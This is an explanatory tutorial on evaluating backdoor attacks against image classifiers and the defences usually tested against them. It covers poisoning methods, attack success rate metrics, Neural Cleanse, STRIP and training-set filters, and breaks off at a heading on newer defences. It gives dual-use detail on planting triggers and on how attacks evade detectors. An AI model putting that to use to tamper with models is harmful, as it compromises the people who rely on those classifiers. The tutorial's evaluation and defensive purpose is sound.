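# How backdoor attacks on image classifiers are tested against pre-processing and defences

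## How a backdoor attack on an image classifier is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as ten kinds of object or 43 traffic signs. It uses a neural network that learns from a training set of labelled pictures, so anyone who can alter those pictures, or who runs the training, has some influence over what the finished model does. A backdoor attack is tampering intended to make the model return the attacker's chosen label (the target class) whenever a certain pattern, image change or object (the trigger) is present, and behave normally otherwise.

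In an early example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a recogniser for US traffic signs and tampered with its training pictures so that it would classify a stop sign bearing a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, as a speed-limit sign. It did so for 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on untampered pictures, so an owner who checked it on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to reject it.

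Papers that propose such attacks usually also claim that the trigger still works after someone shrinks or compresses the picture, that known defences miss it, and that it works when photographed. Nearly all of these claims rest on two percentages, which are easy to misread without knowing who the attacker was, which images the researchers counted and what an untouched model would have scored.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

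Take a training set of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a picture and its correct label. The attacker picks $M$ of the pictures and adds the trigger to each; write $T(x)$ for the picture $x$ with the trigger in it, and $y_t$ for the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered:

$$\rho = \frac{M}{N}$$

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, distinguishes two ways of labelling the altered pictures. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the label from $y$ to $y_t$, so the poisoned sample is $(T(x), y_t)$. In a clean-label attack, the picture keeps its correct label and the sample is $(T(x), y)$.

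Training adjusts the network until its answers fit the labels as well as possible. Suppose some pictures of trucks and cats carry a small patch and the label "bird". Nothing else in them suggests a bird, so the easiest way to fit those labels is to treat the patch as a sign of a bird. The network still learns the ordinary task from the untouched pictures. Clean-label poisoning, where the patched pictures keep their correct labels, is harder because the network can use the bird itself to fit the label "bird", with little reliance on the patch.

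In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they added a patch and changed the labels, 88.12% of triggered test images were classified as the target class, compared with 2.60% when they used the same patch but kept the correct labels.

Those 25 pictures are 0.05% of the training set but 0.5% of the target class, and a clean-label paper may quote either figure. Gu and colleagues' procedure creates a smaller ambiguity because it adds poisoned copies to the training set and leaves the originals in place. One copy for every ten originals is 10% by their count but about 9.1% of the enlarged set. These differences matter because the poisoning rate affects the results. In the experiments in *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger sizes, colours and positions, attacks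 generally succeeded more often as the rate rose, but the classifiers lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Attacks tested at different rates have therefore not been tested under the same conditions.

Four triggers recur throughout this literature:

- **BadNets** puts a small visible patch on the picture, for instance a few bright pixels in a corner.
- **Blended**, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole second image $k$, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the picture: $T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, with a small $\alpha$ making it faint.
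- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing and bends the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and tugged at it.
- **Narcissus** adds a faint perturbation, computed to look to a network like a strong example of the target class, to a few correctly labelled pictures of that class.

The trigger used in testing sometimes differs from the one in the training data. Zeng and colleagues kept each pixel of the poisoned training images within 16 brightness levels (out of 255) of its original value, then tripled the trigger's strength to 48 levels for test images. They argue that people look less closely at images at test time, which is plausible. But the claim that nobody would notice the poison may then apply to a weaker trigger than the claim that the attack nearly always works.

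### Attackers who supply data and attackers who run the training

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can only slip in a small number of pictures. Zeng and colleagues assume someone similar, who also has examples of the target class and a general idea of the task. The attacker in Nguyen and Tran's paper has "total control over the training process" and hands the victim a finished model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, sort their attacks along this line: BadNets and Blended count as data poisoning, WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls training. (Gu and colleagues did allow their attacker to run the training, but the attack itself needs little more than poisoned data.)

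Results for attackers who control training are not comparable with results for attackers who only contribute data. In WaNet, Nguyen and Tran trained the network on poisoned pictures and also on correctly labelled pictures warped in other, random ways, so that it would react only to one particular warp. Without the randomly warped pictures, the network was about as accurate and the attack about as successful, but Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a finished model for suspiciously small triggers, caught it. The attack therefore evaded Neural Cleanse because of how they trained the model. Their settings poison about 10% of the training examples and randomly warp another 20%. Someone who contributes 25 pictures to a stranger's data set cannot control training in this way, so WaNet's results against defences are weak evidence of what that person could achieve.

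A modest score by an attacker who only supplied data can be more worrying than a high score by one who needed much more access.

### The two percentages

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model $f$ labels correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images, drawn from other classes, that the model assigns to the target class. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, write it over the set $D_{\text{nt}}$ of test images whose true label is not $y_t$:

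$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{nt}} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}$$

The ASR excludes images of the target class because even a model with no backdoor would correctly assign most of them to that class. The clean CIFAR-10 model in Zeng and colleagues' comparison recognised 93.6% of birds, the target class, and had an ASR of 0.44%. If they had counted all 10,000 test images, including 1,000 birds, the model would have classified about 936 birds and 40 other images as birds, assuming the trigger did not stop it from recognising birds. Its ASR would then have been 9.8%.

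*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines ASR over the whole test distribution, including images from the target class. This makes little difference when an attack works 99% of the time, but a large one when a defence has reduced ASR to 10%. On a ten-class data set, that 10% could mean the defence succeeded completely or only partly, depending on whether the formula counts target-class images. With 200 classes of equal size, the target class can add at most half a percentage point.

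Papers also differ in how they define ASR. Chen and colleagues count a hit only if the model gives the target class a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than most definitions. Some attacks aim to convert only one source class, and their ASR covers only that class. Nguyen and Tran also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the model should assign each image to the class after its true one. On CelebA, a set of face photographs that they sorted into eight classes, the ASR was 78.58%, against 99.33% for the single-target attack. Much of this shortfall probably reflects the classifier's ordinary mistakes rather than a weaker backdoor, because the network must identify a face's class before it can shift it to the next one, and its clean accuracy was only 78.73%. The all-to-all ASR was slightly below the clean accuracy on all four of their data sets, which supports this explanation.

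Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the target class separately, because a victim who compared classes might notice the drop.

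### Why a clean model needs a score as well

A trigger can change a model's answer even when the model has no backdoor, for example by covering part of the object or happening to resemble the target class. The ASR of a clean model, one trained on unaltered data, measures how often this happens and is the baseline for judging the poisoned model's ASR. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the clean-label patch had an ASR of 2.60%, compared with 0.44% for the clean model, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

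A clean model's attack success rate (ASR) is usually low enough to ignore, but it can be high. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) describes triggers optimised to work on models that contain no poison, and reports success rates comparable to those of earlier backdoor attacks. With such a trigger, an ASR of 90% on a poisoned model would not be evidence that the poisoning had any effect. Testing a clean model matters most for attacks like Narcissus, whose trigger is designed to carry strong features of the target class. The comparison is fair only if researchers show the clean model the same trigger at the same strength.

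Gu and colleagues' traffic signs give a milder case. Putting the yellow square on the signs lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. Eight points of harm came from the sticker, before any tampering. (On the same stickered signs a network with a backdoor meant to cause random errors scored 1.3%, so there the conclusion is safe.)

Chen and colleagues add a different kind of control. They test the poisoned model on images with a wrong trigger, excluding images from the target class, and expect an ASR of 0%. A high ASR would mean that the model reacts to anything odd in the image. The model would still be compromised, but it would not have the backdoor that the paper describes.

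### The order of a test

A full test starts by training two models of the same design, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and ideally several of each. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often varies widely between repetitions because the attacker usually picks the pictures to poison at random. Their experiments show that this choice matters more at low poisoning rates. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models with eight different random warps and got an ASR of 99.40%, give or take 0.21 points. This small spread suggests that WaNet performs consistently at a 10% poisoning rate, but it doesn't show how much results would vary for an attack that uses only three poisoned pictures.

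Next the researchers measure clean accuracy and ASR for both models with no defence in place. The test can end here if the attack has failed. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Zeng and colleagues found that the dirty-label patch reached an ASR of only 0.39% at a 0.05% poisoning rate, so that model could not be used to judge a defence.

The researchers then test the attack with an image operation such as shrinking, blurring or compression. A pre-processing defence applies the operation to every image before classification, since the defender does not know which ones carry a trigger. If $g$ is the operation, the researchers compare $f(g(T(x)))$ with the target class and $f(g(x))$ with the correct label. They need to measure both percentages again and, strictly, the clean model's floor too, because an operation that confuses a classifier may make it assign more images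 to the target class by accident.

The researchers then run defences designed to counter backdoors. Some return a repaired model or a filtered training set, and the researchers evaluate these with the same two percentages. Others flag a model or an image as suspicious, and for these the researchers measure how many backdoors they detect and how often they flag a clean model or image.

The earlier steps usually take place in the digital setting, where software adds the trigger to the image file. The last step repeats the measurement in the physical setting, where the trigger is in the scene or on a print and reaches the model through a camera. Papers do not always follow this order, and the camera test is often by far the smallest. Nguyen and Tran ran theirs before testing the defences. They used a phone to photograph 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen, and obtained a clean accuracy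 of 98% and an ASR of 96%. That ASR is 48 hits out of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99%. Gu and colleagues photographed one real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work in the physical setting, but a single photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### An invented example

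In a made-up example, a researcher poisons a CIFAR-10 model and adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class. The model assigns 8,910 of them to the target class, an ASR of 99%. The researcher then applies an image operation to every image, and the number falls to 2,043, or 22.7%. The table gives two possible explanations for the drop.

| Invented figures | Before the operation | After: mild operation | After: destructive operation |
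|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images sent to the target class | 8,910 (99%) | 2,043 (22.7%) | 2,043 (22.7%) |
| Triggered images given their correct label | 60 (0.7%) | 6,300 (70%) | 2,700 (30%) |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 92% | 46% |
| ASR of a clean model | 0.5% | 1% | 15% |

The drop in attack success from 99% to 22.7% is the same in both columns, so a paper that reported only that figure would not distinguish the two cases. In the mild case, the operation stops the trigger from working on most pictures and leaves the classifier usable. In the destructive case, the classifier is no longer usable because it gives more than half of ordinary pictures the wrong label, and most of the remaining "attack success" is the kind of error that a model without a backdoor also makes. Even in the mild case, 2,043 pictures still get the label the attacker wants, and as Riaz and Yu point out, one is enough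 for an attacker who can try candidates on a private copy of the model.

Real results can come close to the destructive column in the invented table. *SAGE* (2026) compares methods for cleaning poisoned training data, though against attacks that target single chosen images and use no trigger. In one of its settings, a filter called Deep k-NN reduced the ASR to 20% but left the model with an accuracy of 55.84%.

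In the opposite failure, clean accuracy falls while the ASR stays high. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports this for a model with a Blended backdoor. As the experimenters added increasingly strong random noise to the input images, clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.4%, then 64.5%, then 46.0%. The ASR over the same four steps was 100%, 100%, 99.9% and 99.5%.

Wu and colleagues use a score that folds the two changes together, the defence effectiveness rate. With $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ for the fall in ASR and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ for the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, it is

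$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. In the invented example, the mild operation scores 0.87 and the destructive one 0.64, so the ranking is correct. But a score of 0.64 still implies that the destructive operation is better than doing nothing, and few owners would agree, because it leaves the classifier wrong more often than right.

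## The defences that attack papers usually test against

Attack papers that claim to evade known defences usually test against some of the same eight methods, most of which date from 2018 to 2021. These methods differ in what the defender needs to run them and in what they produce.

| Method | What the defender must have | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | The model and some clean images | A repaired model |
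| Neural Attention Distillation | The model and some clean images | A repaired model |
| Neural Cleanse | The model and some clean, labelled images | A verdict on each label, a reconstructed trigger and, if wanted, a repaired model |
| STRIP | The model's output probabilities and some clean images | A verdict on each incoming image |
| Grad-CAM | The model's inner workings and an image | A heatmap, with no verdict |
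| Spectral Signatures | The training set and a guess at how much of it is poisoned | A smaller training set and a retrained model |
| Activation Clustering | The training set | A verdict on each class and a list of suspect images |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The training set and control of training | A model trained to resist the poison |

### Verdicts and repairs need different scores

ASR and clean accuracy are enough to judge a repaired model, but not a detector, which flags images without changing the model. A detector is judged by its true positive rate, the share of triggered images it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags.

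A detector's true positive rate and false positive rate mean little without each other, since a detector that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100%. The false positive rate matters a lot in practice because triggered images are rare. If a system handles 10,000 images a day and one carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

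Neural Cleanse and similar detectors judge whole models, so each model tested is one trial. If researchers train one poisoned model and Neural Cleanse fails to flag it, that single miss is very little evidence about the detection rate. Estimating the rate would take dozens of poisoned models, plus a similar number of clean ones to measure false alarms.

Methods that filter the training set need to be judged on both the share of poisoned pictures they remove and the ASR and clean accuracy of a model trained on what is left. A filter that removes 90% of 250 poisoned pictures still leaves 25, and that many were enough for Zeng and colleagues' dirty-label patch.

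### Repairing a finished model

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a company that pays an outside firm to train its classifier and gets back a network that may contain a backdoor. They assume that the company has kept some clean images that the firm never saw. Their method builds on an observation by Gu and colleagues that some neurons, the small units that make up a network, give almost no output on ordinary pictures but respond to the trigger. If those neurons carry the backdoor, the company can remove them from the network with little effect on how it classifies ordinary pictures.

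1. The defender runs the clean images through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the picture for local patterns).
2. She removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal.
3. She stops when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, which Liu and colleagues set at 4%.
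4. She trains the remaining network briefly on the clean images, a step known as fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning does a good deal of the work. Liu and colleagues tried the method on backdoors in a face recogniser, a speech recogniser and a traffic-sign detector, with these results:

| Attack success rate | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
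| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning alone often fails because training on clean images changes only the neurons those images activate and leaves the dormant ones unchanged. The traffic-sign row uses a different measure because that attack was meant to cause any wrong answer. Liu and colleagues computed one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. The remaining 28.8% therefore includes ordinary mistakes and is not comparable with the ASR of an attack on one target class.

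Attack papers usually plot clean accuracy and ASR against the number of neurons removed. In Liu and colleagues' networks, both curves are flat at first, while pruning removes neurons that do nothing. ASR collapses once between 68% and 82% of the neurons are gone, and clean accuracy falls later. An attack paper claims evasion when its ASR curve stays high until clean accuracy has collapsed.

Such a graph covers only the pruning, so a paper that reports nothing else has tested half of the method. A fair reading takes the ASR at the point where the defender's stopping rule would have ended the pruning. The defender does not have the trigger, so she cannot see the ASR curve and choose the point where the backdoor is weakest.

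Fine-Pruning depends on the backdoor using neurons that clean images leave dormant. But Liu and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to both clean and triggered images and signal the trigger by how strongly it responds. Wang, Yao and colleagues also report in *Neural Cleanse* that the performance of one of their traffic-sign models dropped rapidly when they applied Fine-Pruning to it.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) offers a way to repair a model without removing neurons. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, then uses that copy as a teacher for the original model, the student. The student trains on the same images, with an added penalty when it responds most strongly to different parts of an image than the teacher does.

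"Looking" has a definite meaning here. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids $F_1, \dots, F_C$, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Squaring the grids and adding them gives an attention map, $A = \sum_k F_k^2$, which is large wherever the layer responds strongly. With $A_S$ and $A_T$ for the maps of student and teacher, the student minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \sum_{\text{layers}} \left\lVert \frac{A_S}{\lVert A_S\rVert} - \frac{A_T}{\lVert A_T\rVert} \right\rVert$$

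where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification error and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Attack papers report the ASR and clean accuracy of the repaired student.

The method helps only if fine-tuning weakens the backdoor in the teacher. Otherwise, teacher and student attend to the same places and the penalty has nothing to correct. This could happen with the traffic-sign network above, which had 92.1% ASR left after fine-tuning. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that the method left a "non-negligible" ASR and lowered accuracy. They attribute this to comparing attention maps only within the same layer depth, and propose matching the relations between maps as well. Their version cut ASR by up to 94.85% more across six attacks, though that figure is the best case and comes from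 their own comparison.

### Searching a model for a small trigger

A model with a backdoor contains a shortcut: a small change to almost any picture sends it to the target class. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts. The defender takes each label $y$ in turn, supposes that it is the target class, and searches for the smallest patch that would move clean images of every other class into it. The patch consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

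$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot p$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0 the picture stays as it was. The search minimises

$$\ell(y, f(x')) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over the clean images. The first term is the error in reaching label $y$. The second, the sum of all mask values, is roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still converts more than 99% of the images.

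A network with ten labels yields ten patch sizes. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD, to test whether one of them is suspiciously small. The defender takes the median size, then each label's distance from it, then the median of those distances, which is the MAD. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. A label is suspect if its index exceeds 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

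Here are ten invented sizes, in order:

| Label | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 12 | 49 | 55 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 75 | 80 |
| Distance from median | 52 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Anomaly index | 4.38 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.35 |

The median is 64, halfway between 62 and 66. The two middle values of the ten sorted distances from the median are 7 and 9, so the MAD is 8, and 1.4826 × 8 is 11.86. Label 6 scores 52 / 11.86 = 4.38, and the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with label 6 as its target class. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would have given label 6 a score of only about 2.5, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. If label 9 had needed a patch of 100, its index would have been 3.0, but the rule ignores unusually large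 patches.

If label 6 instead has a patch of 42, it is still the smallest of the ten, but its index is 22 / 11.86 = 1.85 and the model passes. With these numbers, the model fails only if the patch is smaller than about 40. An attack paper that reports an index of 1.85 has shown that its model passes the test, but a reader would also want to know whether the true target class still had the smallest patch.

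Infecting many labels also weakens the score. If labels 6, 4, 8, 1 and 0 all had patches between 10 and 15, the median would drop to about 40, the MAD would rise to 28, and no infected label would score above 0.75. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on real models. On a data set of 43 types of German traffic sign, detection became very difficult once more than eight labels had backdoors.

In Wang and colleagues' main tests, all six poisoned models scored above 3 and the clean versions scored below 2. Attack papers copy this format, with a bar for the clean model, a bar for the poisoned one, and a line at 2. The rule also flagged some uninfected labels. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 besides the real target. Chance can't fully explain these, because no label in the clean version of the same model passed 2, although about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall that far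 below the median by chance if patch sizes followed a normal curve. Wang and colleagues think those labels really were easier to reach.

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor even if the attacker's trigger was not a patch, as long as some small patch causes the same misclassification. In a face recogniser whose trigger was a square covering about 3,481 pixels, the search found a different patch with a size of 311 that also worked. This may be why Neural Cleanse detected WaNet, which warps the whole picture, until Nguyen and Tran changed how they trained it.

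Large triggers cause more trouble. On the traffic signs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, a white square larger than 14 by 14 needed a patch about as big as those for innocent labels. The limit depends on the task, and on the 1,283-label face recogniser the method still found triggers that covered 39% of the image. A trigger that works only on one source class also escapes the standard search. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. (The standard search on that face recogniser already took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early.)

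Neural Cleanse can also repair a backdoored model, though attack papers often leave this out. The defender stamps the reconstructed patch on a fifth of a small clean sample, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on the whole sample for one pass. In Wang and colleagues' six models, this lowered ASR from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Training on clean images alone left ASR above 93% in the four models with BadNets backdoors.

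The repair can work without the detector. When all 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors, patching every label reduced the average ASR to 2.83%. If the index is below 2, a defender who trusts the threshold would miss the backdoor, but a more cautious defender could still remove it. A badly configured search can also give an index below 2, so an attack paper has good reason to show that its copy of Neural Cleanse catches an ordinary BadNets model.

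### Judging images as they arrive

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) inspects each submitted image and leaves the model unchanged. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not access to its internals. The defender blends the submitted image with each of 100 randomly chosen clean images and classifies the results. If the image is an ordinary picture of a ship, it may be blended with a cat in one case and a truck in another, and the predictions vary. If it contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class.

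Entropy measures this variation. With $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $i$ on blend $n$, the score of an image is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

The entropy score is near 0 when the model is confident in its prediction for every blended image, and with ten classes it can reach $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3. A low score counts as suspicious.

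The defender has no triggered images, so she scores clean ones, fits a normal curve to the scores and sets the threshold according to how many false alarms she will accept. On CIFAR-10, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Accepting 1% of false alarms put the threshold at 0.28, and the defence then detected all 2,000 triggered images. Gao and colleagues use "false rejection rate" for the false positive rate and "false acceptance rate" for the share of triggered images that the defence misses.

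On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, 1.85% of triggered images got through at the same false-alarm rate. That is above the "less than 1%" that Gao and colleagues give as their overall result. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 3% reduced the share that got through to 0.75%.

STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending and acts on almost any picture. The trigger's size matters less, and Gao and colleagues caught a faint cartoon that covered the entire image, a kind of trigger that can defeat Neural Cleanse. They also tested a trigger that had an ASR of 98.2% on seven source classes but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. With this trigger, clean and triggered images had visibly different spreads of entropy, but a defender who had never seen a triggered image would not have known where to put the threshold. An attacker can also weaken the trigger to evade STRIP,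 but the attack then tends to succeed less often. In *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of 12 attacks and 15 defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks with a higher ASR were also more likely to be caught by filters of this kind.

Papers usually support a claim of evading STRIP with two histograms, one of entropies for clean images and one for triggered images, and a remark that they look alike. In a typical case, the 2024 paper *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* describes a test on 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger. The two distributions were very similar, and no image crossed the detection threshold.

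Zero detections out of 20 is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%, and the other classes might behave differently.

Even with thousands of images, similar histograms would be weak evidence, because a detector flags images in the tail of the distribution, while a reader comparing histograms by eye mostly sees the bulk. Suppose that 1% of clean images and 10% of triggered images fall below the detector's threshold, and that the remaining images have the same distribution. The two histograms would look nearly identical, but an attacker who submitted 20 triggered images would have an 88% chance of setting off at least one alarm, compared with 18% for an honest user who submitted 20 clean images.

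Gao and colleagues' results with the cartoon trigger are a real example of this. The highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024, and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035. A threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly, but a histogram with bars of ordinary width would not show the gap.

A paper can settle the question by reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, say 1%, along with the result for a BadNets model under the same settings, and keeping the histogram as an illustration. It would also help to count only triggered images that the model classifies as the target class, since an image on which the attack failed will behave like a clean one.

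Heatmaps are weaker evidence still. Grad-CAM is a general tool for showing which parts of a picture led a network to its answer. It takes the grids $F_k$ from a late layer and works out how much the score $s_y$ for label $y$ would rise if the values in each grid rose a little. Averaging that over all positions gives a weight $w_k$ for each grid, and the heatmap is

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F_k\Big)$$

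In a saliency map of a picture with a BadNets patch in the corner, the bright area tends to lie on the patch rather than the object. Attack papers show saliency maps for a few clean and triggered pictures side by side and argue that the bright areas match.

A Grad-CAM comparison has no threshold or error rate, and the reader cannot tell how the pictures were chosen. Triggers such as Blended and WaNet change the whole image, so the heatmap has no single spot to highlight, and one would expect it to look normal even if the backdoor were easy to detect in other ways. Wu and colleagues list Grad-CAM in their benchmark as an analysis tool, but they list SentiNet as a defence. SentiNet uses similar heatmaps to cut out suspicious regions and tests them on other images, which produces a verdict that can be measured.

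### Looking for the poison in the training set

A defender who trains her own network on data from strangers can also examine the training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a defence in which she first trains a network on the whole suspect set, including any poisoned images. For every training image, she then records the outputs of one of the network's later layers. This long list of numbers is called the image's representation. Images that the network treats alike have similar representations.

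Suppose that 5,000 of the images labelled "bird" are birds and 250 are aeroplanes with a trigger. The network has learned to rely on the trigger, so the 250 representations are shifted in a common direction. Within each label, the defender subtracts the average representation $\bar r$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the remaining vectors spread out most, known as the top singular vector. Each image with representation $r_i$ gets the score

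$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender discards the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch. She discards 1.5 times as many images as her upper estimate of the number poisoned.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of its clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The score separates the groups, apart from a small share of errors, if

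$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition requires the averages to lie about 11$\sigma$ apart with 5% poison, and about 35$\sigma$ apart with 0.5%, the share in the Narcissus experiment. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, it explains why small amounts of poison are harder to find this way. With too few poisoned images, the direction of greatest spread may reflect an ordinary difference between birds.

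In their own tests on CIFAR-10, adding triggered car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of spread along $v$, from 1,017 to 1,884. The same calculation on raw pixels did not reveal the poison. Removal often caught every poisoned image, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

Spectral Signatures does not determine whether a training set contains poisoned images. The defender does not know which class is the target, so she removes images from every class. With an estimate of 250 poisoned images, she removes 375 from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean. An attack paper should therefore report how many poisoned images remain, along with the ASR and clean accuracy after retraining. A histogram of the scores is less informative, for the reasons given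 above for STRIP.

The version a paper ran also matters. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many participants train together, uses the projection on $v$ without squaring it and flags samples far above the mean. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so an implementation has to orient $v$ so that the poisoned samples project above the mean.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same observation but sort the images into groups. The defender trains a network on the suspect set and records the last hidden layer's outputs for each image. For each label, she reduces these outputs to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with 2-means clustering, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples were put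 in a different group from the clean ones.

The clustering always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues give three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves. If the defender believes that at most 10% of a class can be poisoned, she treats a group with 10% or less as poison.
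- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups fit the data. Without trusted data to calibrate it, they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller group is suspect.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect group and asks it to classify that group. She divides the number of images that receive their given label by the number that go to the most common other label, and a ratio below 1 indicates poison.

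In a hypothetical group of 400 images labelled "speed limit", if the new model classifies 30 as speed-limit signs and 350 as stop signs, the ratio is 30/350, or about 0.09, and the group is almost certainly poisoned.

The reclassification rule works because dirty-label poison consists of pictures from another class. In a clean-label attack the poisoned bird images really do show birds, so a new model would probably classify them as birds and they would pass as clean. The size rule can fail when few images are poisoned. If only 25 of 5,000 bird images are poisoned, the best split into two groups may well separate flying birds from perched ones. Activation Clustering's assumptions were never meant to cover clean-label attacks, so evading it is little evidence of how hard such an attack would be to find with a suitable method.

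Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the speed at which a network learns. A patch that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the appearance of a bird, so the error on poisoned images usually drops within the first few passes through the data. The defender trains normally for a short time, sets aside the small share of images with the lowest error, often about 1%, and continues to train on the rest. At the end she makes the network unlearn the images she set aside. With $R$ for the remaining images and $S$ for those set aside, she minimises

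$$\text{average error on } R - \text{average error on } S$$

which rewards the network for getting the suspect images wrong.

The defender doesn't have to find every poisoned image. If they all carry the same trigger, unlearning a few of them weakens the trigger's effect in every image. Attack papers report the ASR and clean accuracy of the final model, and the share of set-aside images that were actually poisoned is also useful to know. The method needs poisoned images that the network learns faster than ordinary ones, and triggers that have something in common. A clean-label attack may break the first condition, and a trigger that differs from image to image may break the second.

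### Stronger defences since 2023

Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes many of the methods above and newer ones, so researchers can test an attack against both using the same code. Three defences from 2023 show how defences have changed.

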